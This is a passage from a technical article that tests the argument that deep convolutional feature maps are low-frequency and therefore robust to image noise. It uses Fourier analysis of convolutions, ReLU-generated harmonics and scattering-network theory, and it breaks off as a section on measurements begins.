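# Frequency content and noise robustness of deep convolutional feature maps

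## Feature maps, spatial frequency and the argument that depth removes noise

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples to recognise what a picture shows. It converts the picture into a series of grids of numbers, called feature maps, which become coarser from the first layer to the last. A photograph 224 pixels wide, for example, can end as a 7 by 7 grid. People who work with these networks often say that the late, coarse maps hold mainly low frequencies, meaning broad shapes and gradual changes of brightness, and that edges and fine texture are gone. They infer that the late maps resist noise, since most noise is fine-grained. This argument combines several claims, and some can be true even if others are false.

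### The convolutional classifier

The basic operation uses a filter, a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant. The result is one number. Moving the filter along by one pixel gives the next number, and once the filter has covered the whole image these numbers form a grid of their own. That grid is a feature map. For an input with several channels $x_c$ (a colour image has three, for red, green and blue), a filter with weights $w_c$ and constant $b$ gives

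$$y[m,n] = b + \sum_c \sum_{s,t} w_c[s,t]\; x_c[m+s,\,n+t].$$

A layer applies many filters to the same input, and each filter produces one channel of the output. A layer with 64 filters therefore turns a three-channel image into 64 feature maps, which together form the input to the next layer. Training sets the filter weights by adjusting them step by step to reduce the network's errors on the labelled examples.

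A convolution can blur an image or pick out fine detail, depending on the filter's weights. If all nine weights of a 3 by 3 filter equal 1/9, each output value is the average of a small neighbourhood, and the map is a blurred copy of the image. This is a low-pass filter, which keeps mainly slow variation. If the middle weight is 8 and the other eight are −1, the output is zero wherever the image is flat and large at an isolated bright dot. This is a high-pass filter, which keeps mainly fast variation.

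A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows most convolutions, setting negative values to zero and leaving positive values unchanged. At a few points the network also downsamples its maps, which means it reduces their resolution. One way to do this is to move the filter in larger steps. A step, or stride, of 2 produces an output with half as many rows and columns. Another way is pooling, which replaces each small block of values with its maximum or average.

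The receptive field of a value is the region of the input that can affect it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives receptive fields for many networks. Two 3 by 3 layers in a row give a receptive field of 5 by 5 pixels, and each time the resolution is halved, later layers widen the field by twice as many pixels as they otherwise would.

The standard example in this literature is ResNet, a family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. The input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels. A convolution with stride 2 reduces it to 112 by 112, and a pooling step reduces that to 56 by 56. Three more convolutions with stride 2 reduce the width and height to 28, 14 and then 7. Global average pooling replaces each 7 by 7 map with its average, and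 a last layer computes 1,000 category scores from these averages. In the 50-layer version, the receptive field of the last map is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the crop, so every value in that map can depend on every pixel.

ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, reaches the same 7 by 7 grid in different steps. *Slimmable ConvNeXt* (2026) describes a network that opens with a 4 by 4 filter at stride 4, halves the resolution between stages, uses GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and also ends in global average pooling. *Reparameterized Multi-Resolution Convolutions for Long Sequence Modelling* (2024) gives the sizes of its maps as 3,136, 784, 196 and finally 49 positions.

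### Spatial frequency, natural images and white noise

Spatial frequency is the rate at which values alternate across a grid. The tool for measuring it is the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which rewrites a grid as a sum of waves. For one channel $F$ with $M$ rows and $N$ columns, the definition that Tang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Defects of Convolutional Decoder Networks in Frequency Representation*, apply to feature maps is

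$$G_{uv} = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} F_{mn}\, e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)}.$$

The coefficient $G_{uv}$ gives the strength and position of the wave that completes $u$ cycles down the grid and $v$ cycles across it. Its squared magnitude is the power at that frequency, and the coefficients together make up the spectrum. The zero-frequency (DC) component, $G_{00}$, is the sum of all the values in the grid, so it determines their average. Global average pooling therefore keeps only this component of each final map.

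The highest frequency a grid can represent is half a cycle per sample, where the values alternate between high and low from one sample to the next. This is called the Nyquist limit, and for an image 224 pixels wide it equals 112 cycles per image. When a network samples a feature map too coarsely, frequencies above the limit appear as lower ones, which is called aliasing.

The cutoff for "low" frequency is a matter of convention. *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation* (Kashyap, 2026) uses a common one, a quarter of the Nyquist limit, to define the low band of a feature map. In a two-dimensional spectrum, the central square that reaches a quarter of the limit in each direction covers one sixteenth of the area, so about 94 percent of the coefficients lie outside the low band.

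The count matters because white noise, which results from adding an independent random number to every pixel, has the same expected power at every frequency. Each band's share of the noise power therefore matches its share of the coefficients, and about 94 percent of the power lies above the low band.

Unlike white noise, natural images have amplitudes that fall roughly in inverse proportion to frequency, as 1/f. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* describes this as a ubiquitous characteristic of most natural scenes. *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* connects it with scale invariance, meaning that a scene shows similar structure when zoomed in or out. If amplitude goes as 1/f, power goes as 1/f², while the number of coefficients at a given distance from the centre of the spectrum grows in proportion to f, so each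 doubling of frequency has the same share of the power. There are about 6.8 doublings between 1 and 112 cycles per image, and 4.8 of them lie below 28 cycles, a quarter of the limit. An ideal 1/f image therefore has about 71 percent of its power (excluding the average level) below 28 cycles, compared with about 6 percent for white noise.

This is an average over scenes, and individual scenes vary widely around it. *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments* confirms the power law with new measurements, but these include scenes with exponents from −0.20 to −1.74 (1/f corresponds to −1). An image with an exponent of −0.20 would have only about 11 percent of its power in the low band, hardly more than noise does.

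### From 224 pixels to 7

A 7 by 7 map has a Nyquist limit of 3.5 cycles across its width. The map spans the whole image, so the limit is also 3.5 cycles per image, compared with 112 for the original image. The sequence for the 50-layer ResNet of He and colleagues is as follows.

| Stage | Grid | Nyquist limit, cycles per image | Channels | Values in all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image | 224 × 224 | 112 | 3 | 150,528 |
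| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 56 | 64 | 802,816 |
| Second stage | 56 × 56 | 28 | 256 | 802,816 |
| Third stage | 28 × 28 | 14 | 512 | 401,408 |
| Fourth stage | 14 × 14 | 7 | 1,024 | 200,704 |
| Fifth stage | 7 × 7 | 3.5 | 2,048 | 100,352 |

The last map is low-frequency by construction when frequency is measured in cycles per image. The same would be true in a network with random weights, or in one that amplified noise a thousandfold, so this fact alone cannot be evidence of robustness.

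Measurements are needed to determine whether a trained network's final maps contain mostly low frequencies in cycles per sample. A final map with the same value in all 49 cells has all its power at zero frequency. A map with one active cell and 48 zeros, which a channel tuned to a small object might produce, has equal power at all 49 frequencies. A quarter of the Nyquist limit is less than one cycle across a 7×7 grid, so the low band contains only the average, and 98 percent of the single-cell map's power lies outside it.

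Some apparent disagreements in the literature may result from the choice of frequency unit. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of an image-generating network, describes the deeper layers as limited in handling high frequencies because they operate at lower resolution. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, report that ResNet amplifies high-frequency signals, and *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) likewise reports that the high-frequency signal becomes richer as a ResNet gets deeper. But Park and Kim scale frequency to the grid of each map, so "high" always means close to that map's own Nyquist limit. A map can therefore be rich in frequencies that are high for its grid and still hold nothing above 3.5 cycles per image.

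The coarse grid is also a poor guide to which image details the map depends on. For example, if an image consists of fine stripes, with 56 cycles across the image, a filter tuned to those stripes produces a wave at 56 cycles. The ReLU cuts off the wave's negative half, and pooling averages what remains to a positive value that is nearly the same everywhere. The resulting map is flat, so it has the lowest possible spatial frequency, but its value indicates that the image contains fine stripes. If the stripes are replaced with plain grey, the map drops to zero.

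Trained networks do contain channels of this sort. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) identifies fifteen channels in one early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond where fine texture on one side meets a smooth area on the other, as at the edge of a sharply focused hummingbird against a blurred background. These channels take input from two groups of channels in the preceding layers, one responding to fine texture in general and the other to coarse texture. The article also reports similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all at about 30 percent of the network's depth. Because these layers are early, the finding does not settle what happens in the last map, but it does show that networks learn to represent the presence of fine texture as a value at a position. Such a value can be kept on a much coarser grid than the texture itself would need.

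The feature maps also have room for such values. By the fifth stage of the table, the grid has one position for every 1,024 in the image, but the number of channels has grown from 3 to 2,048, so the stage still holds two thirds as many numbers as the image.

### Four meanings of "low-frequency"

"Low-frequency" can describe the spectrum of a layer's feature maps, which one measures by taking the DFT of each channel and seeing where the power lies. Tang and colleagues and Park and Kim use the term this way. The single-cell and flat maps above have different spectra.

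The claim may instead be about sensitivity, meaning how much the layer's output changes when the input image contains a wave of a given frequency. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) defines sensitivity to a frequency as the size of the representation (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) when the image is a pure sinusoid of that frequency. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) uses a procedure from neuroscience, feeding trained networks striped patterns of fixed contrast and varying fineness and recording the average response of every channel. The channel tuned to 56 cycles is high-frequency in this sense, even though its map is low-frequency.

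Another possibility is that only low image frequencies can be decoded from the layer. To test this, one can fit a simple predictor that estimates the original image's power in each frequency band from the layer's values. Kitessa and Zhao (2026) did this in *Beyond Compression* for vision transformers, which work mainly by attention instead of convolution. A layer can be sensitive to a band even if that band can't be decoded from it. For example, if a layer reacts strongly to two bands in exactly the same way, no predictor can determine from its values which of the two was present.

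The remaining meaning concerns the smoothness of a function, not positions in an image. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in 784-dimensional space, and a classifier is a function that assigns an output to every point. The function has low frequency if its output changes slowly as the point moves, and high frequency if the output flips back and forth over short distances. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call this "response frequency", distinguish it from "image frequency", and state that they mean only the former. Their frequency principle is that networks often fit the low response frequencies of a target function before the high ones. For example, a network learning sin(x) + sin(2x) first comes close to sin(x) and fits the sin(2x) term later. They observed the same order in networks, including the convolutional classifier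 VGG16, learning to classify digits and small photographs. Other researchers call the effect spectral bias.

Frequency here describes how quickly the labels change from one image to another, which is different from spatial frequency within an image. The low-frequency part of the labels comes from replacing each image's label with a weighted average of all the images' labels. The weights depend only on the distances between whole images and shrink as those distances grow. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves these distances unchanged, so the labels remain exactly as smooth a function of the images, even though each image's spatial spectrum changes drastically.

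Xu and Zhou (2020), in *Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster*, extend the idea to depth. They cut a network in two at some layer and consider the task left to the second part, which is to produce the right labels from the first part's outputs. Their deep frequency principle is that this remaining task "biases towards lower frequency during the training" when the cut is deeper. Frequency here describes the relation between a layer's outputs and the labels, not spatial patterns in a feature map. Roughly, as it falls, images with the same label come to lie in the same region. Xu and Zhou tested the principle on four variants of an 18-layer ResNet, each with one convolutional part fewer than the last, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Before training, the remaining task had a higher frequency in the deeper variants, but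 it moved towards low frequencies faster as training went on. The principle also held across the hidden layers of a network without convolutions, where each layer is a list of 500 numbers and so has no spatial frequency.

Some published papers confuse the two kinds of frequency. *Spectral Roll-off Points Variations* (2021) restates the frequency principle as the finding that networks first learn low-frequency components "of model input". *FGD2HF* (2026), which proposes a method for outlining objects in images, argues from a general spectral bias of neural networks to a limited ability to capture fine detail. Tang and colleagues distinguish the two kinds, and call the one they study "a fully different type of frequency". A smooth function does give some protection against noise, because its output changes little under any small change of the input. But this applies to coarse changes as much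 as fine ones, so it gives no reason to expect special resistance to high spatial frequencies.

### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in place, the argument that depth removes noise reads:

1. Each layer smooths its input.
2. Downsampling discards the fine detail that remains.
3. Noise is mostly fine detail.
4. So noise in the image disturbs the deep maps little.
5. So a classifier that decides from the deep maps is robust to noise.

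If the first two premises held exactly, the network would remove almost all white noise. A network that only filtered out everything above 3.5 cycles per image and then sampled a 7 by 7 grid would keep 49 of the 50,176 coefficients of each colour channel. White noise would lose all but 1/1,024 of its power, so its typical size in each value would fall by a factor of 32. An ideal 1/f image would keep about a quarter of its power. Any network that came near this would be barely affected by noise that visibly ruins a photograph.

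Premise 3 is the safest if the noise is white, because the 94 percent figure then follows from counting. The premise fails for fog and uneven lighting, which also degrade photographs but are mostly coarse. Fine detail also includes useful parts of the image. *Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU* (2020) associates high frequencies with both "details and noise" and adds that they are important for contours and borders.

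*Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (2021) uses premise 1 to explain a measurement. It found that convolutional networks were robust to noise with a period of about 3 pixels, and explains this by saying that 3 by 3 filters average out anything with a period shorter than their own width. This assumes that trained filters are mostly averaging filters, since a filter like the dot detector would do the reverse. Small filters are also poor low-pass filters. An ideal low-pass filter removes everything above a cutoff frequency and leaves everything below it untouched. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) notes that approximating it well takes much larger filters than single layers usually have, although a stack of small filters may learn to act as a larger one. A 1 by 1 filter cannot smooth at all, because it scales every frequency equally, and two of the three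 convolutions in each block of the 50-layer ResNet are 1 by 1.

*Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU* supports premise 2 with the textbook argument that pooling is equivalent to a low-pass filter. Wen and Jacot (2024), in *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?*, show that networks with nearly the smallest possible weights for their task use their first few layers to reduce the input to a few frequencies and channels, and they take this as a motivation for downsampling. A coarser grid loses nothing if the network has already confined its maps to a few low frequencies. This does not establish whether detail still present at downsampling disappears or comes back as aliasing.

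Step 4 does not follow from premises 1 and 2. The premises describe the spectrum of the maps, whereas step 4 is about sensitivity to what is in the input image, and the striped picture with its flat map shows that the first does not determine the second. The measurements in *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* also count against the inference. The same networks that tolerated noise with a period of 3 pixels were particularly vulnerable to noise with a period of 6. On a 224-pixel image, a period of 6 pixels is about 37 cycles, roughly ten times the highest frequency a 7 by 7 map can represent. If detail too fine for the last grid vanished, this noise would do no harm. Where networks do favour low frequencies, depth may not be the cause. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, argue from theory and experiments that convolutional networks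 are sensitive to low frequencies because the images they learn from have most of their power at low-to-mid frequencies.

Whether the disturbance in a deep map is "little", as step 5 puts it, depends on its size relative to the differences the classifier uses to tell images apart. Noise sensitivity is the mean squared change that image noise causes in a layer's output, divided by the mean squared difference between the outputs for two different images. Suppose that from one layer to the next, the change due to noise shrinks to a half and the difference between two images shrinks to a tenth. Noise sensitivity then rises 25-fold, even though the change due to noise is smaller.

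## How convolution and ReLU change the spectrum of a feature map

Part of the first premise, that each layer smooths its input, can be settled mathematically. A typical layer consists of a convolution, which is linear, and a ReLU, which is not. The convolution strengthens or weakens frequencies already in its input but cannot create new ones, whereas the ReLU creates both lower and higher frequencies.

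### One matrix per frequency

Convolving a pure wave with a filter produces a weighted sum of shifted copies of that wave, so the output is a wave of the same frequency. Only its height and position can change. The gain at that frequency is the factor by which the filter multiplies the wave's height.

With many channels, the gain becomes a matrix. Take the DFT coefficients of all the input channels at one frequency $[u,v]$ and list them in a vector $\mathbf{g}_{uv}$, and do the same for the output channels in $\mathbf{h}_{uv}$. For maps with $M$ rows and $N$ columns, Tang and colleagues prove that

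$$\mathbf{h}_{uv} = T_{uv}\,\mathbf{g}_{uv} + \delta_{uv}\,MN\,\mathbf{b}, \qquad (T_{uv})_{dc} = \sum_{s,t} w_{dc}[s,t]\; e^{2\pi i\left(\frac{us}{M}+\frac{vt}{N}\right)}.$$

The entry in row $d$ and column $c$ is the gain of the filter weights that connect input channel $c$ to output channel $d$. The factor $\delta_{uv}$ is 1 at zero frequency and 0 elsewhere, so the constants $\mathbf{b}$ affect only the average level. The output at $[u,v]$ depends only on the input at the same frequency. If several convolutions are applied in sequence without a ReLU between them, their matrices multiply to give $T^{(L)}_{uv}\cdots T^{(2)}_{uv}\,T^{(1)}_{uv}$ for the whole stack at that frequency.

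Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, had already proved an equivalent result about singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. The singular values of a convolutional layer are the singular values of its per-frequency matrices, collected across all frequencies. One can therefore test directly whether a trained layer is low-pass by taking the DFT of its weights and computing the singular values at each frequency.

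These results assume a stride of 1 and wrap-around padding, in which a filter that runs off the right edge of a map continues at the left edge. Most classifiers pad their maps with zeros instead, and *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) notes that the decomposition by frequency then no longer holds. Sedghi and colleagues treat wrap-around padding as an approximation. It is good for large maps but gets worse as maps shrink, because the filter touches the padding at a larger share of positions. For a 3 by 3 filter, that share is under 2 percent on a 224 by 224 grid but 24 of the 49 positions on a 7 by 7 grid.

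The effect of a convolution on the spectrum depends strongly on its weights. In one dimension with a single channel, the averaging filter [1, 2, 1]/4 has gain cos²(πf) and the differencing filter [−1, 2, −1]/4 has gain sin²(πf), where f is the frequency in cycles per sample. The table gives the amplitude of a wave after each filter, for an input amplitude of 1.

| Frequency, cycles per sample | Averaging, 1 layer | Averaging, 10 layers | Differencing, 1 layer | Differencing, 10 layers |
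| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.854 | 0.205 | 0.146 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 3/8 | 0.146 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.854 | 0.205 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Stacking more layers strengthens the effect of both filters. Ten averaging layers remove almost everything above a quarter of a cycle per sample, and ten differencing layers remove almost everything below it. Depth therefore amplifies whatever frequency bias the filters have, and does not favor low frequencies by itself.

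The two stacks also remove the same amount of white noise. A linear filter multiplies the power of white noise by the sum of its squared weights. The two ten-layer filters have the same weights apart from their signs, so each leaves about an eighth of the noise power. The averaging stack keeps the broad shapes that hold most of a natural image's power, so the noise becomes smaller relative to the image. The differencing stack removes those shapes, so the remaining noise is large relative to what is left of the image.

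Real layers have many channels, and a layer can smooth its input in some of them without losing information overall. For example, if a layer applies [1, 2, 1]/4 and [−1, 2, −1]/4 to the same input, the next layer can recover that input exactly by adding the two resulting channels, because the filters sum to [0, 1, 0].

Small differences in a filter's weights also affect how much of each frequency it passes. The Sobel and Prewitt filters, two classic 3 by 3 edge detectors, both take a difference in one direction and an average in the other. Sobel averages with weights 1, 2, 1, which removes the finest possible wave completely, while Prewitt's equal weights leave a third of it. In *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain*, Heravi, Aghdam and Puig (2015) started with this pair and then examined learned filters. They plotted the gains of seven first-layer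 filters from GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and found that these passed high frequencies as well as low and middle ones. After looking at several networks, they concluded that trained filters usually pass most frequencies, so noise can reach the last convolutional layer. Their evidence is mostly visual, but it counts against the idea that learned filters are mainly averaging filters.

### When random filters favour low frequencies

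Tang and colleagues also work out when a stack of convolutions is likely to weaken high frequencies. They study decoders, networks that turn a compact description into an image and never reduce the size of a map along the way. In their analysis the weights are random. Every weight in layer $l$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_l$ and standard deviation $\sigma_l$. For one channel and filters of $K$ by $K$ weights, the expected squared gain of $L$ layers is

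$$\prod_{l=1}^{L}\left(\mu_l^2\,|R_{uv}|^2 + K^2\sigma_l^2\right), \qquad |R_{uv}| = \left|\frac{\sin(\pi uK/M)}{\sin(\pi u/M)}\cdot\frac{\sin(\pi vK/N)}{\sin(\pi v/N)}\right|.$$

$|R_{uv}|$ is the gain of a filter whose weights all equal 1. This filter blurs, so its gain is highest at zero frequency, where it equals $K^2$. The term with $\sigma_l$ is the same at every frequency, so any extra gain at low frequencies must come from the mean of the weights.

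For 3 by 3 filters, $|R_{uv}|$ is 9 at zero frequency and 1 at the highest frequency in both directions. If the mean of the weights equals their standard deviation, each layer multiplies the ratio of power at zero frequency to power at the highest frequency by 9. If the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, the factor is only 1.09 per layer, which grows to 2.3 after ten layers and about 70 after fifty. If the mean is zero, the factor is 1 at any depth. Common initialisation methods draw weights with mean zero, but Tang and colleagues say that in their experience the mean usually has a small bias during training.

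Zero-padding also strengthens low frequencies. If the values in a map are random with average $a$, a border of zeros raises the expected power at each nonzero frequency by $a^2$ times a factor that is largest at low frequencies. This happens because the average of the padded map is a broad rectangle of height $a$ surrounded by zeros. The effect is absent when $a$ is zero, but a map that has just passed through a ReLU has no negative values, so its average is positive unless the whole map is zero.

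Tang and colleagues list small filters as another condition that weakens high frequencies, but this is hard to reconcile with the formula. A 1 by 1 filter has $|R_{uv}| = 1$ everywhere, so it passes all frequencies equally, and the preference for zero frequency over the highest frequency grows with filter size. The claim has better support from an experiment on five-layer networks with 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 filters, in which smaller filters gave a larger share of low-frequency power.

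The proofs leave out the ReLU, so Tang and colleagues tested their results on networks that include it. In one test, they compared the measured spectra of a network with ten convolutional layers, ReLUs and zero-padding to the spectra predicted from the matrix product. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, and took a value above 0.8 as confirming the theory. This test is lenient because the largest coefficients dominate cosine similarity. If both spectra peak at low frequencies, the similarity can be high even when the prediction is poor at high frequencies.

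In another of their experiments, the strength of a 50-layer ReLU network's feature spectra grew exponentially with depth, and low frequencies became more prominent. In another set of networks, they drew the weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 and means of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and low frequencies became stronger as the mean increased. Low frequencies were also stronger in a network with zero-padding than in one with wrap-around padding.

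These results do not establish that an image classifier smooths its input. The formula describes an average over random weights. Tang and colleagues report that its independence assumptions also fit fully trained networks, but they present their findings as general trends that do not determine how a specific network behaves. They also warn that the findings "cannot be extended to networks for image classification", because they did not analyse max-pooling. The 50-layer ResNet uses max-pooling. It also reduces its resolution repeatedly, which the networks in these proofs never do.

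### New frequencies from rectification

No stack of convolutions with stride 1 can move content from one frequency to another, but a ReLU can. The simplest case is a cosine wave of amplitude 1. Without its negative half, the wave still repeats at the original frequency, but it is no longer a pure wave. Mallat, Zhang and Rochette (2018), in *Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its exact Fourier coefficients, which amount to

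$$\max(\cos\theta, 0) = \frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\cos\theta + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2\theta - \frac{2}{15\pi}\cos 4\theta + \cdots$$

The rectified wave has a constant term of 0.318, an amplitude of 0.5 at the original frequency (the fundamental) and an amplitude of 0.212 at twice that frequency (the second harmonic). The next term has an amplitude of only 0.042. About 41 percent of the power is at zero frequency, 50 percent at the original frequency, 9 percent at twice that frequency and half a percent above that. A ReLU therefore adds higher frequencies, but in this case it moves over four times as much power down to zero frequency as it moves up.

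These figures are exact for a continuous wave, but on a grid the higher harmonics alias and change them somewhat. For example, the 56-cycle stripes on a 224-pixel image have only four samples per cycle, so the average after rectification is between 0.25 and 0.35, depending on where the samples fall.

When the input contains more than one wave, the ReLU also produces waves at combinations of their frequencies. Kechris, Dan and colleagues (2024) derive these in *DC is all you need* by writing the ReLU of $x$ as $(x + |x|)/2$ and $|x|$ as the square root of $x^2$. Squaring a sum of waves gives waves at twice each frequency and at the sum and difference of every pair of frequencies. Expanding the square root as a power series adds further combinations, whose strengths fall off exponentially.

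The difference frequencies are important for deep maps. Suppose an image contains two waves of amplitude 1, at 50 and 53 cycles per image. Both are far too fine for a 7 by 7 map, whose limit is 3.5 cycles. The waves reinforce where they line up and cancel where they are out of step, so the fine pattern grows and fades three times across the image. Rectifying their sum produces a wave at 3 cycles with an amplitude of about 0.27, which a 7 by 7 map can hold.

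The filters between the ReLUs determine whether the spectrum of the maps broadens or narrows over many layers. A second ReLU directly after the first changes nothing because no negative values remain, so a convolution must make some values negative again before the next ReLU can add new frequencies. Kechris and colleagues compared two networks of alternating convolutions and ReLUs on a one-dimensional signal made of four low-frequency waves. With differencing filters, the spectrum spread across the entire available frequency range. With averaging filters, it stayed narrow because each convolution removed the high frequencies that the previous ReLU had added.

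They observed both effects in a trained network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor. Its first three convolutional layers added harmonics of the heart rate, much as the differencing network had done, and the average pooling that followed removed them. The constant term stayed prominent throughout. The network is one-dimensional and its input is nearly periodic, so this example shows that the effects can occur but gives little evidence of how common they are in image classifiers.

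The constant term, which is the average of the rectified output, carries information about the input. For a wave of amplitude 1, this average is $b/\pi$, where $b$ is the convolution's gain at the wave's frequency. With the differencing filter from the table, coarse stripes at an eighth of a cycle per sample give an average of about 0.05, and fine stripes at three eighths of a cycle per sample give about 0.27.

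Kechris and colleagues demonstrated the effect with an untrained network consisting of one filter with two random weights, a ReLU and global average pooling. The output took different values for waves in three frequency bands, which is enough to tell the bands apart. When amplitudes vary, a single average is ambiguous, because a strong wave with a low gain can give the same value as a weak wave with a high gain. Using both the averaging and differencing filters can resolve the ambiguity. For a wave that varies around zero, their two averages add up to the amplitude divided by π, and the ratio between them depends only on the frequency.

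ReLU adds new frequencies to a filter's output only if that output crosses zero. Mallat and colleagues point out that an averaging filter gives a positive output for a positive input, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The effect is strongest for filters that respond to differences, because their output varies around zero.

### Demodulation and scattering networks

Mallat and colleagues also give a more general description that covers patches of texture as well as endless waves. The output of a filter tuned to a narrow band of frequencies looks like a fast wave whose height, called the envelope, varies slowly from place to place. They show that a ReLU leaves the envelope unchanged and rectifies only the fast wave, so the formula for the rectified cosine applies at every position, multiplied by the local envelope. The ReLU's output therefore contains the envelope multiplied by 0.318, the original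 fast wave at half its height, and harmonics. The envelope is a low-frequency map of where the fine texture is and how strong it is.

Recovering a slow envelope from a fast wave is called demodulation in radio engineering. Scattering networks, which are convolutional networks with an unusual structure that makes them easier to analyse, do this more cleanly than a ReLU can. They usually have fixed filters, called wavelets, instead of learned ones. Each filter is complex-valued, equivalent to a pair of real filters whose responses are a quarter of a cycle apart. Instead of applying a ReLU, the network takes the modulus, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared responses. For a pure wave, the responses are proportional to cos θ and sin θ. Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the modulus is the same everywhere, so the fast oscillation is removed.

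*Energy Propagation in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wiatowski, Grohs and Bölcskei, 2017) analyses what such layers do in sequence. It assumes that each filter is high-pass, so it blocks a range of frequencies around zero, and analytic, which in one dimension means that it passes only positive or only negative frequencies. Under these conditions, the modulus in every layer moves the content of each map towards low frequencies. A separate low-pass filter then extracts the low-frequency part and adds it to the network's output. The higher-frequency remainder goes on to the next layer, where the process repeats.

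"Energy Propagation in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" proves that the energy still travelling through a scattering network falls with depth. The guaranteed rate is polynomial in general and exponential for broad families of one-dimensional filters. By the paper's estimate, eight wavelet layers are enough to collect 95 percent of the energy of an input with a limited range of frequencies. Fine detail leaves the feature maps by becoming low-frequency output. With suitably scaled filters, the complete output of the infinitely deep network has energy proportional to the input's, so only a zero input produces a zero output.

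The amount of detail that can be recovered from that output depends on how many numbers it contains. *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* (2016) reports image reconstructions from scattering coefficients. With far fewer coefficients than pixels, reconstruction worked only for images whose wavelet responses were sparse, meaning mostly close to zero. One such image was reconstructed nearly perfectly, apart from a shift in position. Reconstruction quality was good for a wider range of images when there were as many coefficients as pixels.

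Even in networks that use the modulus as their nonlinearity, depth does not always narrow the spectrum of the feature maps. Wiatowski, Grohs and Bölcskei (2017) report in *Topology Reduction in Deep Convolutional Feature Extraction Networks* that the modulus centres a band on zero frequency but also roughly doubles its width, though they stress that they have numerical evidence for this and not a proof. For wavelets, they estimate that the range of frequencies in the maps changes by a factor of $r^2 - 1$ per layer, where $r$ determines how wide a band each wavelet covers. The range therefore shrinks with depth if $r$ is below √2 (about 1.41) and grows if $r$ is above it.

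### From scattering networks to ordinary classifiers

Ordinary classifiers don't meet most of the assumptions behind the demodulation theorem. Their filters are real-valued and respond equally to positive and negative frequencies, so they are not analytic. Training may produce averaging filters as well as high-pass ones. Each filter sums over many input channels, whereas a scattering network filters every map separately. A classifier usually makes its decision from the last layer alone, not from outputs collected at every depth, so detail that a late layer drops is lost unless another channel has kept it. The exponential guarantee for wavelets allows downsampling only by a factor below 5/3 per layer, and classifiers usually downsample by 2.

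The ReLU is another difference. Wiatowski and colleagues state in *Energy Propagation* that it does not demodulate as the modulus does, and that it is unclear whether their proof extends to it. A modulus turns a wave into a constant, while a ReLU applied to a cosine leaves half of the amplitude at the original frequency and adds a second harmonic. A later step has to remove both to leave only the envelope.

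Pooling can be that step. *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (Leterme, Polisano and colleagues, 2022) proves that max-pooling after a real-valued striped filter can approximate the modulus of the corresponding complex filter. If a pooling window contains a peak of the fast wave, the maximum in the window is close to the height of the envelope there. The samples in the window may miss the peak, so the approximation holds only for some frequencies and orientations. Many first-layer filters in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, are striped, and the analysis covers the early layers of several popular classifiers. The early layers of a classifier can therefore come close to demodulation, even though the theorem does not apply to them.

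Envelopes can also be enough for accurate classification. Leterme and colleagues review earlier work on networks that start from scattering coefficients. Versions with entirely fixed filters did well on small image datasets but not on large, varied ones. A later design used fixed wavelets for all spatial filtering and added learned 1 by 1 convolutions, which only mix channels. It matched the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet. This makes it plausible that ordinary classifiers use similar information, but it is not evidence that they do.

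The theory therefore allows a layer to smooth its input but does not guarantee it. It also allows a smooth map to depend on fine detail in the image, which matters for noise because a ReLU rectifies noise in the same way as texture. Suppose that white noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to a plain grey image. The differencing filter removes the grey and leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.61, which is positive as often as it is negative. In a linear network, averaging over a large area would cancel this noise almost completely. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so if the noise is normally distributed, the average over the map is 0.24.

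Averaging over a larger area brings the result closer to 0.24, not to zero. Fine stripes of amplitude 1 produce a similar value, 0.27, in the same channel, so it is hard to tell a noisy grey image from a clean striped one by the pooled output alone. Noise shifts the average less where the map is well above zero, because the ReLU then passes the noise unchanged and averaging can still cancel it. But in channels that respond to fine texture, noise can raise the average of an otherwise flat map, and later smoothing cannot remove this increase.

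## Measured frequency content of feature maps at different depths

Theory allows a trained layer either to smooth its maps or to sharpen them, so measurements have to settle which one happens. A common measure compares the finest wave in a map with the map's average level:

$$\Delta = \log A(\pi,\pi) - \log A(0,0).$$

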